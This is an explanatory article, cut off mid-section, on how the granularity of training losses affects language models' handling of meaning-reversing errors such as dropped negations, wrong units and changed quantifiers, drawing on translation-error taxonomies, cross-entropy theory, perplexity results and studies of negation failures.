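# Loss granularity and meaning-reversing errors in language models

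## Small edits that reverse meaning, and what a training loss is

To train a language model, developers score its predictions, or the text it writes, and adjust the model to improve the scores. Loss granularity is the size of the piece of text that each score covers, which can be a single word, a marked stretch of text, one claim in an answer, or the whole answer. The choice of size matters for errors that change only one word, such as omitting "not", replacing "most" with "all", or writing "gram" instead of "milligram". Such an error can give the reader an instruction contrary to the original, in a sentence that still reads well.

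Much of the evidence on how different training objectives handle such errors comes from machine translation, where anyone who knows both languages can check a translation against its source. Researchers in the field have argued since the 1960s about how to grade translation errors.

### Tokens, losses and rewards

A language model processes and generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The lecture slides *Transformers* (Wollowski, 2024) illustrate this with the probability of "fish" after "Thanks for all the". The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the first and largest stage of training as next-token prediction repeated over a vast amount of text.

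The sentence "Most patients should not take more than 5 mg per day ." has twelve tokens if each word, the numeral and the full stop count as one each. (Real systems split some words further.) Training on it therefore involves twelve predictions. For the fourth, the model is given "Most patients should" and assigns a probability to every possible next token, including "not", "take" and "avoid". A translation model is also given the source sentence.

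A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction was, and training adjusts the model in many small steps to reduce it. The standard loss, cross-entropy, also called log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so it falls as that probability rises.

The "correct" token here is simply the one in the training text. In translation, that text is the reference, a human translation against which the output is compared, and any other wording departs from it, whether the wording is good or bad. The loss at the fourth position depends only on the probability the model gives to "not", and doesn't account for what the sentence would mean without that word. The model doesn't generate any text during this calculation. When it predicts the fifth token, its context contains the true "not", however little probability it gave that word.

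The alternative is to let the model write a complete output and score that. The score is usually a reward, a number that training tries to increase, whereas it tries to decrease a loss. The score may come from a person, a second model that imitates people's judgements, or a metric, which is an automatic score of output quality. Such objectives are called sequence-level because they give one number for the whole output, whatever its length. That number does not show which words raised or lowered it, so the training method needs a rule for dividing credit and blame among the tokens. Scores can also apply to units between a token and the whole output, such as each claim in a long answer or an error span, which is a stretch of output that someone has marked as wrong.

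The unit that receives the score and the size of the penalty for each kind of error are separate design choices, though they are easy to confuse. A whole-sentence score can be designed to fall to zero over one missing word, and a token-by-token score can give "not" the same weight as "the".

### One sentence, five versions

The dosage sentence will serve as the reference throughout. Here it is with five alternatives.

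| Version | Text | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Most patients should not take more than 5 mg per day . | |
| (a) | Most patients should take more than 5 mg per day . | "not" dropped; a ceiling becomes a floor |
| (b) | Most patients should not take more than 5 g per day . | "mg" becomes "g"; the ceiling rises a thousandfold |
| (c) | All patients should not take more than 5 mg per day . | "Most" becomes "All"; the exceptions disappear |
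| (d) | Most patients should not take more than 5 mg each day . | "per" becomes "each"; same instruction |
| (e) | The majority of patients must not exceed 5 mg daily . | nearly all the wording; same instruction |

Versions (a), (b) and (c) contain meaning-reversing edits, used here in a broad sense to mean changes of one or a few words that give the text a contrary or dangerously different meaning. The four kinds of edit at issue are a negation added or lost, a changed quantifier or degree of certainty, a wrong number, and a wrong unit. The table has no version with a wrong number, but writing "50" for "5" would do the same kind of damage as (b) on a smaller scale.

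Version (c) is ambiguous, since "All patients should not" can mean that no patient should or that not every patient should. The first reading errs towards caution, which is bad mainly for the minority who need a higher dose. Version (e) has "must" where the reference has "should", which is slightly weaker. A strict editor might object to the change, but hardly anyone would take the wrong dose because of it.

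### Which small edits count as critical

WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs competitions on shared data. Its 2021 competition in quality estimation, the scoring of translations without a reference translation, using only the source text, included a track in which entrants predicted whether a translation contained a critical error. Specia's *Critical error categories and examples*, drawn from the guidelines for the professional translators who labelled the data, defines the five categories: deviations in toxicity (hateful, violent or profane content), in health or safety risk, in named entities, in sentiment polarity or negation, and in numbers, units, dates and times.

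Version (a) falls under the negation category, which covers any negation that the translation introduces or removes, with or without an explicit negative word. Specia's examples, given in English back-translation, include "Don't buy this product!" turned into "Do buy this product!" and "unbelievable" turned into "believable", a change of only two letters. The category also includes changes in certainty, so replacing "possibly" with "with certainty" counts as critical even though it negates nothing.

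Errors in numbers and units share a category. Translating "20 kilometres" as "20 miles" is a critical error, and so is changing a meeting from 8am to 8pm. Translating "0 Celsius" as "32 Fahrenheit" is not a critical error, because the translation converts the number along with the unit, though changing only one of them would be wrong.

Quantifiers have no category of their own. The clause about certainty is probably the closest fit for (c), since changing "most" to "all" overstates a claim much as changing "possibly" to "with certainty" does, but this is an extrapolation from the guidelines. Later users of the scheme have read the category broadly. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) tested language models as detectors of critical errors, and one of its prompts describes the category as covering meaning that the translation has materially strengthened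 or weakened, as well as meaning it has flipped. A changed quantifier fits that description.

Specia's counterexamples show that not every shift of emphasis is a critical error. For instance, "I never said this" may become "I did not say this". In another example, the writer strongly recommends throwing a product in the garbage. Omitting "strongly" is acceptable, but changing "garbage" to "basket" is critical, even though each change affects only one word, because a shopper would then read the warning as an endorsement. The guidelines also accept "They was expecting a report" and "seeing the his wife", which are ungrammatical but mislead nobody. Version (d), which contains no error, is clearly acceptable under these rules.

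Al Sharou and Specia (2022), in *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation*, tested whether people could apply the five categories. They define critical errors as translations whose meaning deviates drastically from the source, so that they can mislead and may have health, safety, legal, reputational, religious or financial consequences. The system can mistranslate something, delete something critical, or add content that the source never had. Version (a) is a deletion and (b) a mistranslation. In the gravest case they cite, reported in the *Guardian*, machine translation turned a Palestinian worker's Arabic post saying "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested the worker.

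They added two categories to the five. One is for instructions that would no longer lead to the intended outcome. The other is for critical changes of meaning that fit nowhere else, such as a changed quantifier that doesn't seem to fit the certainty clause. The categories can overlap. For example, a lost "not" in a dosage instruction is both a negation error and a safety risk.

They chose 100 sentences from the WMT data, all comments by Wikipedia users, and translated them into Chinese, Italian and Arabic with Google Translate, Bing and Systran. Three translators per language marked whether each sentence contained a critical error and, if it did, named the type of the first one they found. This is a clear example of a coarse unit combined with a heavy penalty for small edits. Each sentence gets a single mark, which one word can change but minor errors can't, however many there are.

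The translators agreed well on the yes-or-no question. Average kappa, a statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.83 for Chinese, 0.75 for Italian and 0.71 for Arabic. For the type of error, it fell to 0.62, 0.55 and 0.42 respectively. Agreement had been low among the three translators who labelled each item in the original WMT annotation, and Al Sharou and Specia attributed part of their improvement to training the annotators. Their results call for some caution because they picked the sentences by hand, half of them for features likely to cause machine translation errors, and they suspected that two of the Chinese annotators had worked together.

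Their counts are weak evidence of how common each kind of error is. Toxicity dominated because the sample was full of swearing, and negation and number errors each averaged less than one sentence in the hundred for every language. Google Translate's Arabic version of one comment dropped a "not", which turned restaurants that did not serve pork into restaurants that did. Another translation changed "two and a half times" the permitted length to "double". Some annotators also disagreed because, when the translation was fluent, they read only that and didn't check the source. Nothing in the translation would alert such a reader to an error like (a).

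Machines have also had trouble with this data. Chopra and colleagues measured detection with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their best result on the 2021 English–German data was 0.51, from a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small, old OpenAI model. The same model reached 0.94 on a newer set that combines artificially inserted errors with manual checking. Chopra and colleagues attribute the gap to subtler shifts of meaning in the 2021 data. The low agreement among the original annotators is at least as plausible an explanation, since no detector can reliably match labels that the annotators disagreed on.

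### Severity

W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines the severity of an error as a grade, from neutral to critical, that reflects the error's effect on the usability of the text. Most professional evaluation of machine translation now follows the MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) framework. An evaluator marks each error and gives it a type and a severity, and a formula converts the marks into penalty points.

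The wording of the grades varies. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) set the pattern for research use in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They call an error major if it may confuse or mislead the reader, either because the meaning has changed significantly or because the error is in a prominent place. A minor error is one a reader would notice without being misled. Their scoring ignores the length of the error, because they found that length added little once type and severity were known. A missing comma is normally trivial in their scheme, but leaving out the one in "Let's eat, grandma" is a major error.

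They also left out the critical grade, reasoning that its definition depends on how the text is used and that raters would apply it subjectively. This is defensible for general news translation, but it makes "major" the top grade for an individual error, so version (a) gets the same grade as mistranslations that merely confuse. The brief instructions to raters in *Error Span Annotation* (2024) explicitly group seriously changed meaning, difficulty of reading and reduced usability under "major".

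Institutions that depend on translations tend to keep the extra grade for critical errors. The European Parliament's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024) defines a critical error as one that makes the content unfit for use or re-use. The definition quoted in *Crossing the Threshold* (2023), a study of how machines translate idioms, adds the risk of serious physical, financial or reputational harm. The grade also depends on the text's purpose. The study's evaluators marked most errors in numbers and names as major, but noted that the same errors would generally be critical in a business document.

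Researchers disagree about how finely translation errors can be graded. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, consider the split into major and minor too crude for current systems and use five levels, from blemishes that native speakers might overlook to critical errors. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, doubt that any score for a single sentence can be trusted, because trained linguists differ over the extent, type and severity of the same error. Lommel and colleagues attribute these differences to the ambiguity of language itself. Their objection is strong against (c), where two careful readers could disagree about what the sentence means before considering harm. It is much weaker against (b), because a reader can check whether the source has milligrams or grams, and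 the harm from a thousandfold overdose depends on the drug, not on how anyone reads the sentence.

By severity, then, (a) and (b) are the worst, (c) is arguable, and (d) and (e) are harmless. By the number of words changed, (a) to (d) are equally close to the reference and (e) is far from it. Every training objective ranks the five versions in its own way. For each objective, we need to ask which versions it scores as close to the reference, and what in its construction makes them close.

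## What next-token training charges for a missing "not"

Next-token training scores only the reference dosage sentence and never compares the five versions. Version (a) therefore affects the loss only through the probability that the model put on "take" instead of "not" at the fourth position.

### The loss and its gradient

At each position the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. With z(v) for the logit of token v and p(v) for its probability, the loss at one position is

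−log p(correct) = −z(correct) + log Σ exp z(v)

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The logarithm is natural, so losses come out in units called nats.

Training uses the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each logit rises. The first term on the right contributes −1 for the correct token and nothing for the others. The second contributes exp z(v) divided by the sum, which is p(v), for every token. The gradient is therefore p(v) − 1 for the correct token and p(v) for every other token. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the same form for ordinary fine-tuning.

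Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "not", 0.3 to "take" and 0.05 to "never", with the last 0.05 scattered over other words. The gradient with respect to the logits is −0.4 for "not", 0.3 for "take" and 0.05 for "never", so a training step raises the logit of "not" and pushes "take" down six times as hard as "never". "Take" would reverse the instruction and "never" would keep it, but the difference in force comes only from their probabilities, because neither the loss nor the gradient contains a term for what a token means. If those two probabilities were swapped, the step would push "never" down six times as hard as "take", and the loss would be the same.

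Every position also counts equally in the total loss. Ruan and colleagues consider this a flaw in training for mathematical reasoning, where a small share of the tokens determines whether the answer is right.

### Why "token-level" is the wrong complaint

Token-level cross-entropy is already a loss on whole sentences, so the problem can't all be blamed on the size of the unit. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sentence is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the token losses add up to minus the logarithm of the sentence's probability. If each token in a twelve-token sentence has probability 0.6, the sentence has probability 0.6¹², or about 0.0022, and its loss is 6.13 nats, which is twelve times 0.51. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) state in *Language Generation with Strictly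 Proper Scoring Rules* that token-level and sequence-level cross-entropy are the same loss.

The confusion comes partly from the name "sequence-level", which the field usually reserves for objectives that score a model's own outputs. Those objectives can penalize some errors more than others, whereas cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the reference. This difference has little to do with length. Suppose two translation models both give the reference a probability of 0.3, so both have a loss of 1.20 nats on this sentence. The first gives another 0.3 to version (a), which tells patients to exceed the limit. The second gives that 0.3 to version (e), the harmless paraphrase, and almost nothing to (a). A penalty of 1 for (a) and 0 for (e) would separate the models, with an expected penalty of at least 0.3 for the first and nearly 0 for the second.

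### How much "not" is worth

If the model gives "not" a probability of 0.6, the loss at that position is 0.51 nats. Later in the sentence the model has to predict "per", where "a", "each", "every" and "daily" would have worked just as well. If it spreads its probability evenly over the five, "per" gets 0.2 and the loss is 1.61 nats. The loss is about three times as large for the harmless word choice as for the doubtful negation, and the gradient on the correct token's logit is twice as large (−0.8 against −0.4).

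This comparison makes cross-entropy look a little worse than it is, because training runs over many texts. If translators use the five wordings equally often, the pushes at "per" point in different directions from text to text and cancel. The loss of 1.61 nats remains however long training goes on, but it doesn't teach the model anything wrong. The pushes at "not" mostly point the same way, since nearly every translator who reads a negation in the source writes one.

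Negation words make up a small share of all tokens, so predicting them better barely lowers the mean loss. Suppose that 1 token in 100 is a negation word, that the model gives these words an average probability of 0.90, and that its mean loss over all tokens is 2 nats. Raising 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the chance of missing a negation from one in ten to one in a hundred. The loss on each negation word falls by about 0.095 nats, but the mean loss falls by only about 0.001 nats, or 0.05%. Making every other token about 0.1% more probable would lower the mean loss by the same amount. Raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999, which might matter a great deal to a hospital, would lower the mean loss by only another 0.005%.

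Cross-entropy loss is high when the model gives the correct word a very low probability. If the correct word is "not" and the model gives it a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6 nats, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. But the loss provides only a weak incentive to turn a fairly reliable "not" into a very reliable one.

### The case for cross-entropy

There is a good argument that cross-entropy trains models to keep negations, and nothing above shows otherwise. The argument begins with weather forecasting, where a scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no forecast gives a forecaster a better expected score than her true belief, and strictly proper if every other forecast gives a worse one.

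Cross-entropy is strictly proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Suppose that 97 of every 100 training texts have "not" in a given context and the rest have "take". A model that gives "not" a probability of 0.97 and "take" the remaining 0.03 has an average loss of 0.135 nats. If it gave "not" 0.90 instead, the average would be 0.171, and at 0.99 it would be 0.148. Gneiting and Raftery add that estimates based on a strictly proper rule approach the true parameters as the sample grows, and that maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy, is a special case.

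On this view, the loss does not need a term for meaning, because meaning already governs which words people write. If translators put "not" wherever the source has a negation, a model can match their choices only by tracking negation in the source. The words after "not" help too, because a model that uses the "not" in its context predicts them better. For example, "more than 5 mg" is more likely after "should not take" than after "should take".

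Shao and colleagues explain why the logarithmic scoring rule became the standard. It is the only strictly proper rule that is local, meaning it depends only on the probability of what actually occurred. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁴ possible twelve-token sentences, too many to sum over. Because the logarithmic rule is local, the loss can be computed for whole sentences without that sum, but it also does not depend on which wrong word was likely.

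Other proper scoring rules become practical when applied one token at a time, and Shao and colleagues trained translation and summarisation models this way with two of them, the Brier and spherical scores. They report substantial improvements from changing only the loss. The Brier score, which sums squared differences between the forecast and the outcome, depends on how the model spreads its probability over the wrong tokens. If the correct token, "not", has probability 0.6, the score is worse when one wrong token has the other 0.4 than when four wrong tokens share it. But the score is the same whether that one wrong token is "take" or "never", so these gains can't come from penalising serious errors more heavily.

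Cross-entropy also gives some protection under measures chosen later. *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (Painsky and Wornell, 2018) shows this for forecasts with two outcomes, such as "not" or no "not", using regret, the excess of a forecast's expected loss over the lowest achievable. The regret under any other smooth, proper and convex loss is at most a constant times the regret under cross-entropy. The constant grows with the size of the penalties, so the guarantee is a thousand times looser for a measure that multiplies every penalty at negation words by a thousand.

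*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) limits how much worse a model's whole outputs can be than human writers', if some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true distribution of texts exactly. The result holds for any quality score between 0 and 1, including one that is 0 for every output with a reversed negation and 1 for every other. The trained model's expected score falls short of the human writers' score by at most the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far the model's distribution of texts is from the true one. That distance shrinks as training data grows, and the bound doesn't depend on the length of the text. With enough data, the model would therefore lose negations hardly more often than people do, even though training never singled out negation. But the bound shrinks only with the square root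 of the amount of data, so making it ten times tighter takes a hundred times as many texts.

Experiments give this argument some support. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked whether base models, which are trained only to predict the next token, assign sensible probabilities to meanings. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped the answers that meant the same thing ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers with a 70% share are right about 70% of the time. Across more than 650 evaluations on mathematics and trivia, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. This was true even of models with under a billion parameters.

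Nakkiran and colleagues explain calibration using the loss. If a model were 70% confident on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, moving some probability away from its most likely answer, in all its wordings, would lower its cross-entropy. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no change of this kind would lower the loss. They assume that training finds the easy improvements, which is plausible but not proved in general. Many models with later preference or reinforcement training were poorly calibrated, as were base models that reasoned at length about mathematics before answering.

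This is good evidence that a loss on tokens can produce sensible probabilities over meanings. But a perfectly calibrated model can still be inaccurate. It might, for example, assign 60% probability to the right dose and 40% to a wrong one.

### Where the argument stops

The "true" distribution in these theorems is the distribution of the training texts. If one in fifty translations in the data is missing a negation, a perfectly trained model will also leave out a negation in one in fifty of its translations.

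Rare contexts are a bigger problem. Suppose "should not take more than" appears in 999 sentences out of 1,000 and "should take more than" in the other one, perhaps because the drug has a minimum dose. A model that ignores the source and always gives "not" a probability of 0.999 has an average loss of 0.008 nats at that position. It is calibrated over the thousand sentences, but it gets the exceptional one wrong whenever it picks the most likely word. Learning to read the source properly would reduce the average loss by at most 0.008 nats. With unlimited data and capacity the model would still learn it, but a real training run has a finite number of steps, and many other improvements would reduce the loss more.

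Capacity also matters because, as Rohatgi and colleagues show, their guarantee fails when no setting of the parameters fits the true distribution exactly, which is surely the normal case for human language. The best available model may be within a small squared distance ε² of the truth, while next-token training returns one whose squared distance is of the order of ε² times the length of the text. In the worst case, no objective that adds up separate token losses avoids this growth with length. Another method avoids it but requires too much computation to be practical. These results come from worst-case constructions and matter more for a long leaflet than for a twelve-token sentence.

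Correct probabilities don't determine which output to show. Suppose a smudged source justifies a probability of only 0.6 for "not". Sampling from the model would drop the word four times in ten, while picking the likeliest word would keep it. If the probability were 0.45, picking the likeliest word could drop it every time. A careful translator would consider how bad each mistake is, or ask for a cleaner copy. Cross-entropy supplies only the probabilities, so the rule for choosing an output has to account for the harm of each mistake.

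In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, about what the training text omits. Training on a sentence stating that it is not safe to drink alcohol when driving makes "alcohol" more probable after the words before it, but gives no direct signal that "alcohol" should be improbable after "When driving, it is safe to drink".

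Researchers tested 12 open base models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, on pairs such as "A Golden Retriever is a" and "A Golden Retriever is not a". A model passed a pair if a given word, here "dog", counted as plausible after exactly one of the two phrases. The models passed only 16% to 23% of the pairs, and the larger models did little or no better than the smaller ones.

The result sounds worse than it is, because a model also fails if the word is implausible in both places. The cut-off depends on how Richardson and colleagues convert token probabilities into plausibility, though the scores were stable when they varied one setting of that conversion. In one of their examples, a very small model gave "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and 0.00003 after "A computer is an", so the "not" raised the probability more than a hundredfold. The low scores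 are therefore evidence that fairly small models handle the logic of negation unreliably, not that they ignore the word "not".

Richardson and colleagues also partly explain why cross-entropy works as well as it does. In their logical notation, training on a twelve-token text requires all twelve predictions to hold, which is the strongest possible constraint on those predictions. The rule for the Golden Retriever pair allows two of four combinations, so it carries one bit of information. They conclude that replacing cross-entropy with such rules might weaken the training signal, and that the rules may be more useful for selecting examples. They haven't trained models using the rules in either way.

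### Label smoothing

Many translation systems use label smoothing, a modified cross-entropy meant to prevent overconfidence. It takes a small share ε of the target probability from the correct token and divides it equally over the vocabulary. In the notation of Shao and colleagues, the new target is (1 − ε)q + ε/m, where q is the old target and m is the vocabulary size. If the correct token is "not", ε is 0.1 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, the target is about 0.9 for "not" and about three in a million for every other token.

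Label smoothing gives "take", "never" and "banana" the same target probability, three in a million. The gradient for each wrong token is its predicted probability minus this target, so smoothing treats all the wrong tokens alike, just as the plain loss does. A smoothing scheme could in principle give more probability to synonyms and none to reversals, but the standard one spreads it evenly.

The lower target probability for "not" has a larger effect. Even where no other word is acceptable, the target is now 0.9. A model that met its targets exactly would give the twelve-token reference a probability of 0.9¹², or 0.28, and a forty-token sentence about 0.015. If it sampled its output, it would write something other than "not" one time in ten, but the result would almost always be nonsense that a reader would notice. Picking the most likely token at each step removes the problem.

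Smoothing is less common in the later training of general language models. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that calibration gets markedly worse after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. They proposed smoothing as a remedy, but it helped much less in some settings, which they link to the model's internal width and vocabulary size. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports growing overconfidence in every language tested, including languages that the tuning data probably lacked. Nakkiran and colleagues, by contrast, found that a model tuned on example answers with plain cross-entropy stayed fairly well calibrated until preference training, but they compared models from only one family.

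### Perplexity as a measure of quality

Developers often report cross-entropy as perplexity, which is e raised to the mean loss per token. A mean loss of 2 nats gives a perplexity of 7.4, about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Because perplexity is based on an average, one bad prediction can have little effect on it. If a model gives every correct token in a 1,000-token leaflet a probability of 0.99, its perplexity is 1.010. If the probability of a single "not" falls to 0.01, the perplexity rises to only 1.015.

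Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that such cases must exist for a large class of models. Their task is to copy a string of zeros and ones. They assume a transformer (the standard design of language model) that encodes position in one of the common ways, always outputs its most likely token, and confidently copies at least one string of every length.

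The proof relies on an earlier theorem that such a model gives nearly the same predictions for two long inputs that differ in a small enough fraction of places. If the string is long enough, flipping one bit changes too little to alter the output, so the model copies the original string correctly but gets the altered one wrong. That error adds one large term to the log-perplexity, among thousands of small ones. As the model's confidence on the original approaches certainty and the strings get longer, the log-perplexity of the wrongly copied string approaches zero.

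The gradient of the average loss on that string vanishes as well, so training can hardly correct the mistake. This happens because the average divides the loss by the string's length. In a plain sum, the flipped bit would keep its full loss. When Veličković and colleagues compared a string of zeros with one that ended in a single 1, both a small purpose-built model and Google's Gemma 3 4B behaved broadly as predicted, though the Gemma results were noisy. A missing "not" in a long document is a close parallel, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a single sentence, where one word is a large fraction of the input.

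Their second argument holds at any length. Suppose a model is right on a fraction a of yes-or-no questions and always gives its chosen answer the probability c. Its log-perplexity is −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c). A model that is right 90% of the time with 99% confidence scores 0.47, and one that is right 85% of the time with 85% confidence scores 0.42. Lower is better, so the less accurate model gets the better score.

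Veličković and colleagues looked for this effect in a model trained to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits has an odd number of ones, saving a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. The scoring rule is working as intended, because it is meant to reward honest probabilities rather than correct guesses. But this result makes perplexity a poor way to choose between models when the texts differ from the training data and the number of errors matters most.

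Perplexity can also mislead in comparisons of nearly identical sentences, because a model may find the correct sentence more probable for reasons other than the word that differs. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, tested this on four open base models. Each prompt contained two sentences that differed in one or a few decisive words, with labels such as "ambiguous" and "unambiguous" either correct or swapped. They measured how much of the change in token perplexities fell on the decisive words.

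For ambiguous sentences, it was sometimes nearly all of the change. For pronoun agreement, nouns of the wrong kind ("respected by some picture") and stereotypes, it was at most about half, and some of the rest fell on the full stop. Prins and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on cues other than the expected ones.

The figure of one half needs care because it comes from a measure that subtracts the contribution of a typical token. In their control test, where the only meaningful difference was one real word among nonsense words, the same measure peaked at about 0.6, not far above one half. We should also expect some spread from a model that reads properly, because changing a word changes how well the later words fit. None of their tasks involved negation, so their results don't show how much of the difference between the reference and version (a) falls on "not" itself and how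 much on the words after it.

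## How often models get negations, quantifiers, numbers and units wrong

### Negation in translation

Translation systems of 2018 and 2019 got the negation badly wrong in 3% to 17% of negated sentences, depending on the source language. In *It's not a Non-Issue*, Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) read the output of systems entered in the WMT competitions for every test sentence with a negation in its English reference, and counted only glaring errors of meaning. The rate was 17.2% for Turkish, 11.0% for Lithuanian, 8.3% for Russian, 7.5% for German and 2.7% for Finnish. One system turned Turkish advice not to run for office if you can't take criticism into a statement that you are a candidate if you can't take criticism.

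Hossain and colleagues trace most of the differences to grammar. Turkish negates a verb with a short syllable inside the word, such as the "ma" in "unut-ma-di-m" ("I have not forgotten"), whereas Finnish uses a separate negative verb that even a non-speaker can spot. Apart from Finnish, the languages whose negation is more like English had fewer errors, but that pattern rests on only four languages.

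They also compared human quality ratings in 17 translation directions, but the results were mixed and are weaker evidence than the hand count. Ratings were measured in standard deviations from each rater's average. The best Turkish–English system scored 0.045 on the whole test set and 0.014 on negated sentences, which is 69% lower but a difference of only 0.031 standard deviations. Translations of negated Finnish, Chinese and Kazakh sentences scored above the average for their test sets.

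Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021) also checked translations by hand in *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, using output from transformers they had trained themselves. The error rate for negation was 4.3% from English into German, 5.2% from German into English, 6.6% from English into Chinese and 8.3% from Chinese into English. Correct paraphrases did not count as errors. In three of the four directions, the most common error was omitting the negation. For example, one Chinese sentence begins with a word for "unhappily" that literally means "not fortunate", but the translation began with "fortunately".

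Another of their tests is similar to comparing the dosage sentence with version (a). The model scored a reference translation and a copy with one negation added or deleted. From English into Chinese, it gave the reference the higher probability in 99.0% of pairs when a negation was added to the copy, but in only 92.1% when one was deleted. Tang and colleagues see this as a bias against negated sentences. Length may explain part of the difference, since deleting a word removes a factor below 1 from the sentence's probability, which tends to raise it.

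By October 2026, even small language models rarely made negation errors in easy sentences. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) reports that six open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters kept negations almost perfectly when translating between English and French, Vietnamese or Chinese. Most of the test sentences had a single clause and used the language's most common negation word. With 100 sentences per language, even a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

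Nguyen and colleagues also showed that these models represent negation as a distinct internal signal. They averaged the difference between a model's internal states for negated and plain versions of 150 sentences, then added or subtracted this average while the model translated other sentences. Subtracting the average computed from English sentences removed the negation in 77% to 99% of translations, depending on the model and the source language.

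### Negation in questions

Models do much worse on negated questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built 105,048 pairs of prompts such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". They drew the originals from six benchmarks covering facts, logical reasoning and images, and negated them with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". A language model screened the pairs and rejected 17%, mostly because "never" had added a reference to time.

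Yoon and colleagues took each question that a model answered correctly in its plain form and checked whether the model gave the same answer to the negated form. For a question asking for the capital of Spain, "Madrid" would be right in the plain form and wrong in the negated one.

| Model | Same answer under negation | Plain questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.1% | 39.3% |
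| Gemma 3-4B | 60.9% | 32.6% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 54.0% | 32.4% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 37.4% | 44.8% |

GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 are commercial models, though no longer their developers' strongest, and the other six are open. Llama and OLMo did not answer the image questions. When a model did change its answer, the new answer was nearly always the kind of thing the question asked for, such as another city.

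These rates can't be used to estimate how often models overlook a "not" in ordinary use, because people rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" Some people would also take the "not" for a mistake and answer "Madrid". Nguyen and colleagues found that four of the eight models, including Llama 3.1-8B, translate negation almost perfectly. A model that reliably translates negations can therefore still be unreliable at answering questions that contain them.

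Yoon and colleagues looked inside the model to explain these failures. A transformer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and neurons, which process it at each position. They altered these parts one at a time, mainly in Gemma 3-12B, and found that "not" causes three changes. Heads that retrieve the original answer draw less on the word "Spain", other heads strengthen the information that the answer should be a city, and certain neurons favour a particular city, such as Paris.

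This suppression doesn't use the answer "Madrid" to decide what to exclude, so the model repeats itself if the suppression is too weak or if its top alternative is the original answer. It repeated itself more often when it was more confident in the original answer. In one attention head, the share of attention on words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated itself. Artificially strengthening the changes in failed cases cut repetition from 100% to 58%, so weak suppression accounts for many of the failures but not all.

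Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, attribute more of these errors to a competing process. They gave six open models 648 pairs of plain and negated prompts, such as the negated "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared the logits of a right and a wrong answer. The models gave the right answer the higher logit for 45% to 58% of negated prompts, compared with 92% to 97% of plain ones. But adding "not" moved the logits in the right direction in at least 95% of cases.

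Zhou and colleagues found that attention heads in the later layers promote words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog", even when "not" precedes it. Disabling attention in those layers raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69%. The two accounts are compatible, because promoting the original answer too strongly and suppressing it too weakly produce the same mistake.

### A training objective for negated questions

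Yoon and colleagues also designed a training objective to strengthen the push, called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training. It starts from the change in logits that "not" already causes and multiplies it by a factor β, which is at least 1:

target = z(plain) + β × [z(negated) − z(plain)]

β is the smallest factor that puts another answer ahead of the original by a set margin. The margin is a fixed share of the original answer's lead on the plain question, so a more confident answer needs a larger reversal.

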